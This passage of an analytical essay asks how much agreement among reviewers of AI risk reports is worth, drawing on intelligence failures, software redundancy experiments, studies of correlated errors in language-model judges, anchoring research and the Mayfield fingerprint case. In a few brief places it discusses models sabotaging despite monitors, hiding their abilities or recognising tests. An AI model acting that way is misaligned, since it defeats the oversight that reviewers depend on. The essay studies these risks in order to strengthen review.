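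A causal network, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, can show which kind of independence applies to a set of opinions. If no opinion influences another, the opinions are independent once their common causes are fixed. They are independent given the truth alone if the truth is their only common cause. The opinions of people who share evidence don't meet this condition, because the evidence is another common cause.

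One of their examples is a team of doctors who rely on a single pregnancy test. Suppose the test misses 5% of pregnancies and each doctor separately misreads 2% of results. If a woman is pregnant, the chance that a given doctor says she isn't is about 7%. Once one doctor has said so, the chance that a second will too rises to 71%, because the first doctor's mistake is probably due to a false test result. But if we know the result was negative, the chance that the second doctor says "not pregnant" is 98%, whatever the first one said. The doctors' answers are therefore independent given the test result, but strongly correlated if we know only that the woman is pregnant.

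### The network behind three verdicts

The network for a developer and its two reviewers starts with the true state of the model. An arrow runs from that state to the developer's test results, and another from the results to the risk report. The developer's choice of which threats to consider also has an arrow to the report. The report has arrows to the internal reviewer's verdict and the external reviewer's. Each verdict also has private causes, such as a page that one reviewer skimmed, or a talk between the internal team and the engineer who ran a test. If all three parties trained in the same research community, that training has arrows to the report and both verdicts.

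If the report is the reviewers' only link to the model, a reader who understood it perfectly would learn nothing more about the model from hearing that two reviewers had endorsed it. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that in a network like this one, an opinion is independent of the truth once the evidence behind it is fixed. Most readers can't understand the report that well, and some can't see the unredacted version. The reviewers help these readers by telling them what the report supports.

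The theorem assumes that no opinion influences another, but both reviewers of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report commented on drafts. One reviewer's early opinion could therefore change the next draft, and through it the other reviewer's verdict. To make the final verdicts independent, a reader would have to hold fixed the early opinions and drafts as well as the published text. A reviewer's complaint may also lead the developer to improve its monitoring, which changes the risk everyone is trying to estimate.

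An external reviewer who runs her own tests can base her verdict partly on evidence that doesn't come from the developer's report. An error in the developer's results can't distort that evidence.

### One source behind almost a hundred reports

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies treated one source as though it were many. In October 2002 they concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that this conclusion rested largely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

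German intelligence officers questioned Curveball and passed on what he told them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency then circulated almost 100 reports based on his account, without trying to find out whether he was reliable. American intelligence officers did not get to question him properly until 2004. Someone who read 50 of these reports and saw that they agreed would have learned that Curveball's story was fairly consistent, but would still have had only one source for it.

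The agencies had a few other sources on the mobile plants. One was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but his claims still went into the estimate that October.

### Inference, evidence and completeness

According to Goldman, a novice usually lacks some of an expert's premises, is less able to judge how well they support the conclusion, and doesn't know many of the objections that could defeat it. Reviewers of a risk report can have the same difficulties, so agreement between them could mean that the conclusion follows from the evidence, that the evidence is true, or that the developer has left out nothing important. A second reading of the same file mainly helps to check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

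American analysts found Curveball's account detailed and technically plausible. The reasoning from it was also sound, since a country with the plants he described could have made biological weapons in them. A hundred more analysts could have confirmed both points without learning whether the plants existed. To find that out, someone had to question Curveball, check where he had worked or inspect the sites he named.

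Suppose one risk report in ten contains a serious error of reasoning, and one in ten, separately, relies on a false but believable figure. A reviewer who reads only the report catches 70% of the reasoning errors and 10% of the false figures, and never objects by mistake. After two such reviewers independently approve a report, the chance that it contains a reasoning error falls from 10% to 1%, while the chance that it relies on a false figure falls only to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but the gap will be large whenever reasoning is much easier than evidence to check from the report alone.

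A developer might report that its monitors catch 90% of planted sabotage attempts and conclude that a real attempt would probably fail. A second reader can point out that a capable model's attempts might be subtler than the planted ones, or that the monitors cover only part of what the model does. If two readers examine the inference carefully and find nothing wrong, their agreement is good support for it, because they are mostly unlikely to have the same lapses of attention. Their agreement is weaker support if both learned the same faulty way of reasoning about monitors.

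The 90% figure itself is harder to check. A careful reader may notice that it contradicts another page, or that it seems too high given what she knows about other companies' monitors. This is the comparison with background beliefs that Lackey describes, and it catches some errors. But if the figure is wrong and looks reasonable, both readers will probably accept it. Their agreement is much stronger evidence for the figure if one of them examined the raw records or repeated the test.

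Omissions are the hardest to find by reading, because the reader has to notice what isn't there. Analysts who relied on the defector's claims needed to know about the fabrication notice, and studying the claims more closely would not have revealed it. A reviewer of a risk report can ask the developer which tests it ran and did not report, but she has to rely on the answer being complete. She can also compare the report's list of threats with her own, which helps only if her list is different. Barnett shows that agreement between two people with complementary skills, who rarely make mistakes in the same areas, can be more convincing than agreement between two people whose errors are merely independent. This is another reason to look for a reviewer outside the field, perhaps in computer security or fraud investigation.

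## Experiments on whether separate judges make the same mistakes

To measure how often judges make the same mistakes without conferring, researchers need to give them many cases with known answers. Software engineers ran an experiment like this with programmers in the 1980s, and computer scientists now run similar ones with language models.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer most of them give. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of separately written programs on the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signals. They hoped the programs would fail independently, so that two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million.

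*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more. A program failed a test if its output differed from that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

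Six of the programs never failed, and another 17 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

Contact between classmates cannot explain the shared failures either. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of the same tests. If the programs had failed independently, they would have shared fewer than one failure on average.

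Some programs failed together because their programmers had misunderstood the same thing. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. But programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. The researchers eventually traced these failures to what the programs had to compute for those inputs. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, a difficult input is a common cause of failure, even if each programmer makes a different mistake.

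Shared failures were still rare, even at ten times the expected number. The published counts imply that when one program failed, any given other program also failed about 2% of the time, compared with 0.07% on tests in general. In the other 98% of cases, a second program would have exposed the failure by disagreeing. Voting therefore still helped a lot, though far less than the independence assumption predicted. A majority of three programs failed on about 0.004% of tests, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. With independent failures, it would have been about 600 times less often.

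### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the results.

The critics pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in which identical faults were rare. The team removed 82 faults before the programs passed their acceptance tests, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the study had not tested independence, because it counted identical faults rather than failures on the same input. A NASA-led team that did test independence, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was a member of that team.

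The critics also called the programs casual classroom work and said that 200 acceptance tests were too few. But the programs failed much less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, where the average failure rate was 27%, although the UCLA tests may have been chosen for their difficulty. More testing might not have helped much, since another study by Leveson, with Timothy Shimeall, found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind shared failures. People who write tests probably overlook the same things as people who write programs.

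Another objection was that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left too little room for the programs to differ, whereas the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it covered only what the program had to do. The UCLA specification also prescribed which algorithms to use, which made the programs more alike. A detailed template for reviewing risk reports would make reviews easier to compare, but it could also make them more alike by leading reviewers to look in the same places.

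The complaint that the programmers were students is harder to answer, though the UCLA experiments used students too. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had none, but this is only an anecdote. Knight and Leveson suspected that professionals would make fewer random errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors might be shared. They claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, and the critics had no good answer to that claim.

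### Experts who weigh the same clues

Most research on human experts measures how closely their judgments match, rather than how closely their errors match. The model by Broomell and Budescu described earlier, of experts who weigh the same clues, does this too. If two experts are equally noisy and spread their weights equally unevenly, the correlation between their judgments is:

[c + (1 − c)B] / ([c + (1 − c)A] × (1 + d))

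Here c is the correlation between any two clues, and d is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. A is the sum of one expert's squared weights, and B is the sum of the products of the two experts' weights on each clue.

Suppose two experts judge cases using the same four clues. One gives the clues weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the other gives them the same weights in reverse order. If the clues are unrelated and there is no noise, the experts' judgments have a correlation of 0.67. If the clues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the correlation between the judgments rises to 0.92, even though the experts rank the clues in opposite order. Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation between clues was usually the strongest influence on how closely experts agree. Two AI risk reviewers could likewise disagree about which of a developer's tests to trust and still reach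 nearly the same estimate, because the tests tend to give similar results.

The lowest published figure Broomell and Budescu cite is a mean correlation of 0.60 between the forecasts of 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine. Each used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages of advertising the magazine would sell. Broomell and Budescu also cite figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economics and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports. They present these as correlations between experts, without separating shared errors from shared accuracy.

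The difference can be large. If two experts' judgments each have a correlation of v with the truth, they will have a correlation of v² with each other even if they share nothing else. When their judgments have a correlation of r, the part that the truth does not explain is:

(r − v²) / (1 − v²)

Broomell and Budescu asked 16 fantasy baseball enthusiasts to value unnamed players from a few statistics. Each of four groups saw a different set of statistics. Judgments had an average correlation of 0.61 in the group whose statistics were least related to one another and 0.88 in the group whose statistics were most related. Individual judgments had an average correlation of 0.66 with the players' actual value, which alone would produce a correlation of 0.44 between judges. If every group was equally accurate, controlling for actual value leaves a correlation of 0.31 in the first group and 0.79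 in the second. The groups were tiny, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that one set of experts can share most of their errors while another shares few.

In most of the model's cases, adding a judge increased the group's advantage over its average member more than giving the existing judges another clue did. But this comparison leaves out any improvement in the average member, which is the main reason to look for a new clue. The result is therefore a poor argument for adding AI risk reviewers instead of evidence.

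### Why the same data can lead to different answers

Studies in which many teams analyse one dataset show that shared information doesn't always produce agreement, so a second reviewer's agreement can still be informative. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds.

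Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and on three others only about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so two teams picked at random would often have disagreed.

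Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) found even less agreement when they asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies (*Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*). The teams' results ranged from large negative to large positive effects, and the identifiable choices in each team's method explained very little of the variation.

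These teams had to decide which cases to leave out, what to control for and which statistical model to use, whereas the experts in Broomell and Budescu's model could only decide how much weight to give each clue. In the brain-scan study, the maps of brain activity behind the teams' answers were often strongly correlated even when the answers differed. Small differences put similar results on opposite sides of a cut-off. In the same way, two reviewers with nearly the same view of an AI model could disagree about whether to call its risk "low" or "very low".

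Most of these studies had no known right answer, so they measured disagreement rather than error. Agreement would have shown that the result didn't depend on one team's choices, but not that the data were sound. In the football study, raters judged the players' skin tone from photographs. If those ratings had been wrong, all 29 teams would have used the same wrong data.

A reviewer who reads only a risk report is more like someone reading one of these teams' finished papers than a member of the team, because the developer has already chosen which test runs to exclude and how to score the rest. Reviewers would be more likely to reach a different answer if they analysed the raw results themselves.

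### Errors that language models share

The August 2026 Anthropic report included a review by Claude, and human reviewers also use language models. Models can answer thousands of questions without conferring, so their shared errors are much easier to measure than people's. There is also commercial interest in whether they make the same mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap code from language models has revived attempts to write many versions of a program.

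Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies.

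Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models could choose the same one without having learned the same misconception. Their measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. When the only verdicts are "safe" and "dangerous", two wrong verdicts on the same case always match, so the important figure is how often both are wrong.

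Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took account of this. They compared how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 94%, their score is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

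Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, comparing models of similar ability from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

They also had nine models grade other models' written answers. The graders gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. This is a reason for caution when a Claude model reviews a report on another Claude model, although grading exam answers is very different from assessing a safety argument.

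### Newer models as judges

The models in those two studies are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge saw two answers to a prompt and had to pick the one the dataset listed as better. The table gives results for 400 such pairs, using the effective-number formula from earlier. "Open-weight" models are ones that anyone can download.

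| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

At these levels of accuracy, an error correlation of 0.56 means that when GPT, Claude or Grok is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. The comparable figure for Knight and Leveson's programs was 2%. Frontier models from different companies had about as many errors in common as Gemini models had with one another.

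The last row shows why judges shouldn't be chosen for their independence alone. Adding eight other models to GPT, Claude and Grok raised the effective number from 1.4 to 3.8, because the added judges made different mistakes. But they also made many more mistakes, so the majority became slightly less accurate.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of the correlation, because when a listed answer is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 4% of the listed answers are wrong, and each judge independently makes a real mistake on 4% of the pairs. The judges will then appear right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed their results for open-weight models, but those models make so many mistakes that a few bad labels hardly matter. For the frontier models, the measured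 correlation of 0.56 may be well above the true figure.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a panel of nine models. The mean error correlation was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Again, some of those 51 may be errors in the answer key. But about half of the wrong answers on these items were "contradiction", which looks more like a shared habit than random labelling errors.

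*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting, a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. Earlier research on human crowds found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common, because events that nobody could have predicted better also produce shared errors. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance and it happens, both are off by 50 points. The human figures also come from other studies, so the difference between people and models is uncertain.

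*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini had the best scores on 62 tasks, but their "fidelity deviation" scores had a correlation of only 0.12. The mean correlation among the weaker models was 0.90. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the opposite trend, so it would be unwise to assume that any two strong models share most of their errors.

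The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found some open-ended problems in mathematics, coding and science that all of them got wrong. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model, probably because one of 67 will usually guess correctly. Correlations between pairs of models also understated how often every model failed together, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Risk reviews are open-ended, so multiple-choice tests could make a panel of AI reviewers look safer than it is.

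### Lower correlation with little benefit

It may seem sensible to pair models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether fixed claims were true. They measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p and q, and those errors have a correlation of r, the rate is:

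pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The share of false claims that two models both accept is the share that independent errors would produce plus an excess from correlation. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered more than whether they belonged to the same family.

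Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the models that contradict themselves least are the hardest to check this way.

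### Applying the results to AI risk reviews

A developer could use this test on AI reviewers now, without knowing the true answer. It could ask a reviewer in one session whether its monitors would catch a certain kind of sabotage, and in another whether the monitors would miss it. Passing would be only weak reassurance, since a capable model can be consistently wrong.

Measured rates of shared error are much harder to apply to AI risk reviewers. They range from 2% for the students' programs to about 60% for frontier models, and the rate for reviewers could fall inside or outside that range. Knight and Leveson chose their test inputs at random, whereas a model that hides its abilities would behave well on the very tests reviewers rely on, which could make shared errors more common. But reviewers also explain their reasoning and can ask for more information, which gives a reader a better chance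 of noticing a shared mistake than matching verdicts alone would.

Measuring directly how often reviewers make the same mistakes would require far more cases than anyone has. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. AI risk review has a similar problem. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of dangerous models would get past both of two reviewers, a researcher would need to see at least one reviewer catch each of about 300 dangerous models in a row.

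Knight and Leveson suggested learning from hardware engineers, who look for faults that could disable every copy of a component and change the design to avoid them, rather than expecting that separate designs will happen to fail differently. For AI risk reviews, this would mean listing what could mislead every reviewer, such as a missing log or a model that recognises tests, and giving at least one reviewer a way to check for each one.

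## Experiments on judging after seeing someone else's conclusion

The programmers and language models in those experiments mostly answered without seeing anyone else's answers. But reviewers of a risk report usually know the developer's conclusion before they start, which may lead them to repeat mistakes they would not have made alone.

### How a first answer changes a second

Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious incident at 2%. A reviewer would have said 10% from the evidence alone, but after reading the developer's figure she says 6%. *Anchoring Revisited* describes several explanations for this kind of shift. She may start from 2% and adjust upwards, but stop too soon, at the first figure that seems plausible. She may ask herself whether 2% could be right, which brings to mind mostly evidence that fits it. Or she may defer to the developer, assuming that nobody would offer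 a figure far from the truth. A simpler explanation is that seeing any small number makes other small numbers easier to think of.

It matters which explanation is right, because deference can be sensible. The developer knows more about the model than she does, and its figure may reflect evidence she hasn't seen. Stopping too soon or searching selectively would pull her towards the figure even if the figure were uninformative.

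Random numbers help to separate these explanations, since nobody has a reason to defer to them. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked experienced legal professionals to choose a sentence after considering a sentencing demand. The demand influenced their sentences when it came from an irrelevant source, when the researchers told them it was random, and even when they threw dice to produce it themselves, so deference can't be the whole explanation.

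Anchors probably work partly because people treat them as information. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that random numbers had a smaller effect than other anchors, or none. The same was true of numbers that people just happened to see and of numbers on a different scale, which counts against the idea that any small number will lower an estimate. Effects were also smaller when people were offered incentives. This fits the explanation that people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon, because people who try harder should keep adjusting for longer. However, they might also search more widely for evidence against the anchor. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked people's eyes during estimation tasks and found signs of both processes.

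### Judges and the size of the effect

*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. The prosecutor's role was filled by a computer science student with no legal expertise. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, about a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

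*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, found that misleading numbers also affected damage awards and sentences in studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges also gave shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years. The cases were hypothetical, and judges may take more care with a real defendant.

Across the studies in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, people who saw a high anchor gave answers about 0.83 standard deviations higher, on average, than people who saw a low one. If answers follow a bell curve, the average answer in the high-anchor group was higher than about 80% of answers in the low-anchor group. The effect remained large after the researchers allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results.

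A meta-analysis of the legal studies, summarised by Palo Alto University, found an effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without. The first result is probably the better guide to the effect of a single anchor, which is closer to the position of AI risk reviewers, who see one figure from the developer rather than a high or a low one. There were signs of publication bias here too. In *Anchoring in Economics* (2020), Li, Maniadis and Sedikides reviewed 53 studies of how anchors affect the prices people will pay or accept, and found a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments had suggested.

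These averages don't apply directly to AI risk reviews. Nearly all the variation between the results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* came from real differences between studies rather than chance, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Risk reports also often state their conclusions in words. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects* notes that words can act as anchors, but it is harder to measure how far a reviewer has moved towards "very low" than towards 2%. The wording of a question can also shape the answers, which is one reason to take seriously METR's criticism of how a staff survey was framed.

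### The false match of Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) investigated how the FBI made this mistake.

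Terry Green, an FBI examiner, ran the print through databases covering more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth on the list, and Green concluded that the print was Mayfield's. Three other people then confirmed the match.

| Examiner | Role | What he knew of earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Terry Green | First FBI examiner | Nothing |
| John Massey | Official FBI verifier, retired and working on contract | Another FBI examiner had declared a match |
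| Michael Wieners | Head of an FBI fingerprint unit | Green and Massey had both declared a match |
| Kenneth Moses | Expert appointed by the court | The FBI had declared the match he was reviewing |

Wieners agreed without doing a complete examination. He told the OIG that knowing Green's and Massey's conclusions had biased him, because he thought highly of their skills. He had been uneasy from the start about the upper left of the print, which didn't match Mayfield's finger, but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch.

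Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other did not think the upper left came from a separate touch, and may have mentioned some concerns to Green in passing. Neither gave a formal opinion, so the official verdicts showed no disagreement within the FBI.

On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, before learning the full reasons for the Spanish result, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Wieners flew to Madrid and presented the FBI's case to about ten Spanish officials, who agreed to look again. According to the Spanish, three teams re-examined the print and found seven features that seemed to match Mayfield's, but also differences they could not explain. They concluded the pressure in the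 upper left was consistent with a single touch.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's, although he called the comparison "quite difficult". The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. A court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and on 24 May the FBI withdrew its identification.

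The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's verdict, so knowing an earlier conclusion does not always prevent dissent. But they had reason to doubt this one, because the other suspects were local Moroccans and an American seemed out of place. The examiners also did not rely on the tiny details, such as the shapes of pores, that the FBI used to support the match.

### What the inquiry blamed

The OIG put much of the blame on an unusual coincidence. Ten features of the print were broadly consistent with both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, and a search of such a large database was likely to turn up someone whose print was confusingly similar. Like the difficult inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, this similarity could have misled several people who never spoke to each other.

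The examiners made the problem worse by reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print to the crime-scene print. Green marked 15 points of similarity, but five of them were at most distortions or breaks in the crime-scene print. He seems to have taken these for features because he could see similar ones in Mayfield's. He appears to have searched selectively for support for a match he already suspected. The OIG thought Green would probably have avoided the error if he had recorded what he could see in the crime-scene print before making a detailed comparison with Mayfield's.

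It also blamed the use of tiny, unreliable details, weak explanations for the differences, and overconfidence when the Spanish disagreed. Mayfield's religion played no part in the original match, because the examiners didn't know it. By the time of the Spanish report, they had learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. The OIG thought this knowledge probably contributed to their failure to reconsider. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

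A panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI was more critical of the verification, and several members thought that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" it. The OIG did not find enough evidence for this. Massey declined to be interviewed and left no record of his reasoning, but he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and he didn't depend on Green for work or promotion. Moses, who had no such ties to the laboratory, reached the same conclusion.

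Moses was free of pressure from colleagues, so his agreement makes office politics a less likely cause of the error. It does not rule out anchoring, because he knew which answer the FBI had given. He was also not entirely separate from the FBI, since Mayfield's lawyers had chosen him from three experts the FBI's laboratory had recommended.

The laboratory's record gives another reason for doubt. Wieners said that since 2001 he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This may be because the first examiners were very careful, knowing that someone would check their work. But if verifiers would have agreed whether or not a match was correct, they were what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors, and their agreement added no evidence for the match.

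### The same prints with a different story

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested whether a misleading story could change an expert's verdict. The participants were five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had judged a pair of prints to be a match in real casework about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

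The five had agreed months earlier to be tested at some point without warning. A colleague then showed each expert the pair of prints that expert had once matched, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

Only one expert stood by the earlier decision. Three now said that the prints definitely did not match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

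Four of the five experts changed their minds, but with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The experiment also had no control group of experts who re-examined their old prints without a story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who saw the same evidence again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of the five would change their minds by chance in only about one in 2,000 experiments. Even if the prints were so difficult that 30% of experts would change their minds anyway, the chance would be about 3%. The story probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

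Dror and colleagues defended their small sample by arguing that if it had been ten times as large, and none of the added experts had changed their minds, about 10% of experts would still have been susceptible. This is a poor defence, because about 10% might change their minds without hearing any story.

The story was also unusually strong, as Dror and colleagues acknowledged. In it, a notorious inquiry had already settled the answer, whereas a risk report gives reviewers only the developer's view. In a later experiment on fingerprint verification, outside information influenced specialists less than untrained people, and mostly made the specialists more reluctant to reach a definite conclusion. Anchoring on a developer's report could similarly lead a reviewer who would probably have objected to find the evidence inconclusive instead.

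### When people see one another's estimates

AI risk reviewers may also learn what other reviewers think. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006, and estimated each answer five times. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. The researchers paid them for being close to the truth, not for agreeing with each other.

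When students could see each other's estimates, the estimates converged, but the group's combined estimate became little or no more accurate. As the range of estimates narrowed, the true answer also tended to end up closer to its edge. Students who saw others' estimates nevertheless became more confident than those who did not. Neither the group's close agreement nor its high confidence was good evidence that it was right.

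But the students did benefit individually. The average squared error of individual estimates equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. The variance fell sharply while the group's error barely changed, so the average student must have become more accurate. Similarly, conferring could improve each AI risk reviewer's estimate while making their agreement less informative.

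A developer's figure can narrow reviewers' estimates in the same way, but with a worse result. Suppose the true chance of an incident is 4%, the developer says 1%, and three reviewers privately estimate 1%, 2% and 9%.

| What the reviewers do | Their estimates | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their private estimates | 1%, 2%, 9% | 8 points | 4% |
| Move halfway to the group's average | 2.5%, 3%, 6.5% | 4 points | 4% |
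| Move halfway to the developer's figure | 1%, 1.5%, 5% | 4 points | 2.5% |

The reviewers agree equally closely in the last two cases, but the developer's figure has pulled their average well below the truth. A reader who sees only the final estimates can't tell how the reviewers came to agree.

Lorenz and colleagues' conclusion also depends partly on how they combined the estimates. A few students guessed far too high, so the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21% of the time. The researchers therefore averaged the logarithms of the estimates, which raised the figure to 77%. But they showed students the ordinary average because it was easier to understand. For the murder question, the true number was 198, the median first estimate was 170 and the ordinary average was 838. Showing students an average like this pulled low guesses upwards, which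 slightly reduced the group's error. With other questions, the same pull might have made the group less accurate.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on both how the initial estimates are distributed and how much a few people dominate the network. The 2011 experiment is therefore good evidence that convergence can be misleading, but not that it always makes groups worse. A risk review in which everyone reads one developer's conclusion has a very centralised network, so its results depend heavily on whether that conclusion is right.

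### When another view improves a judgment

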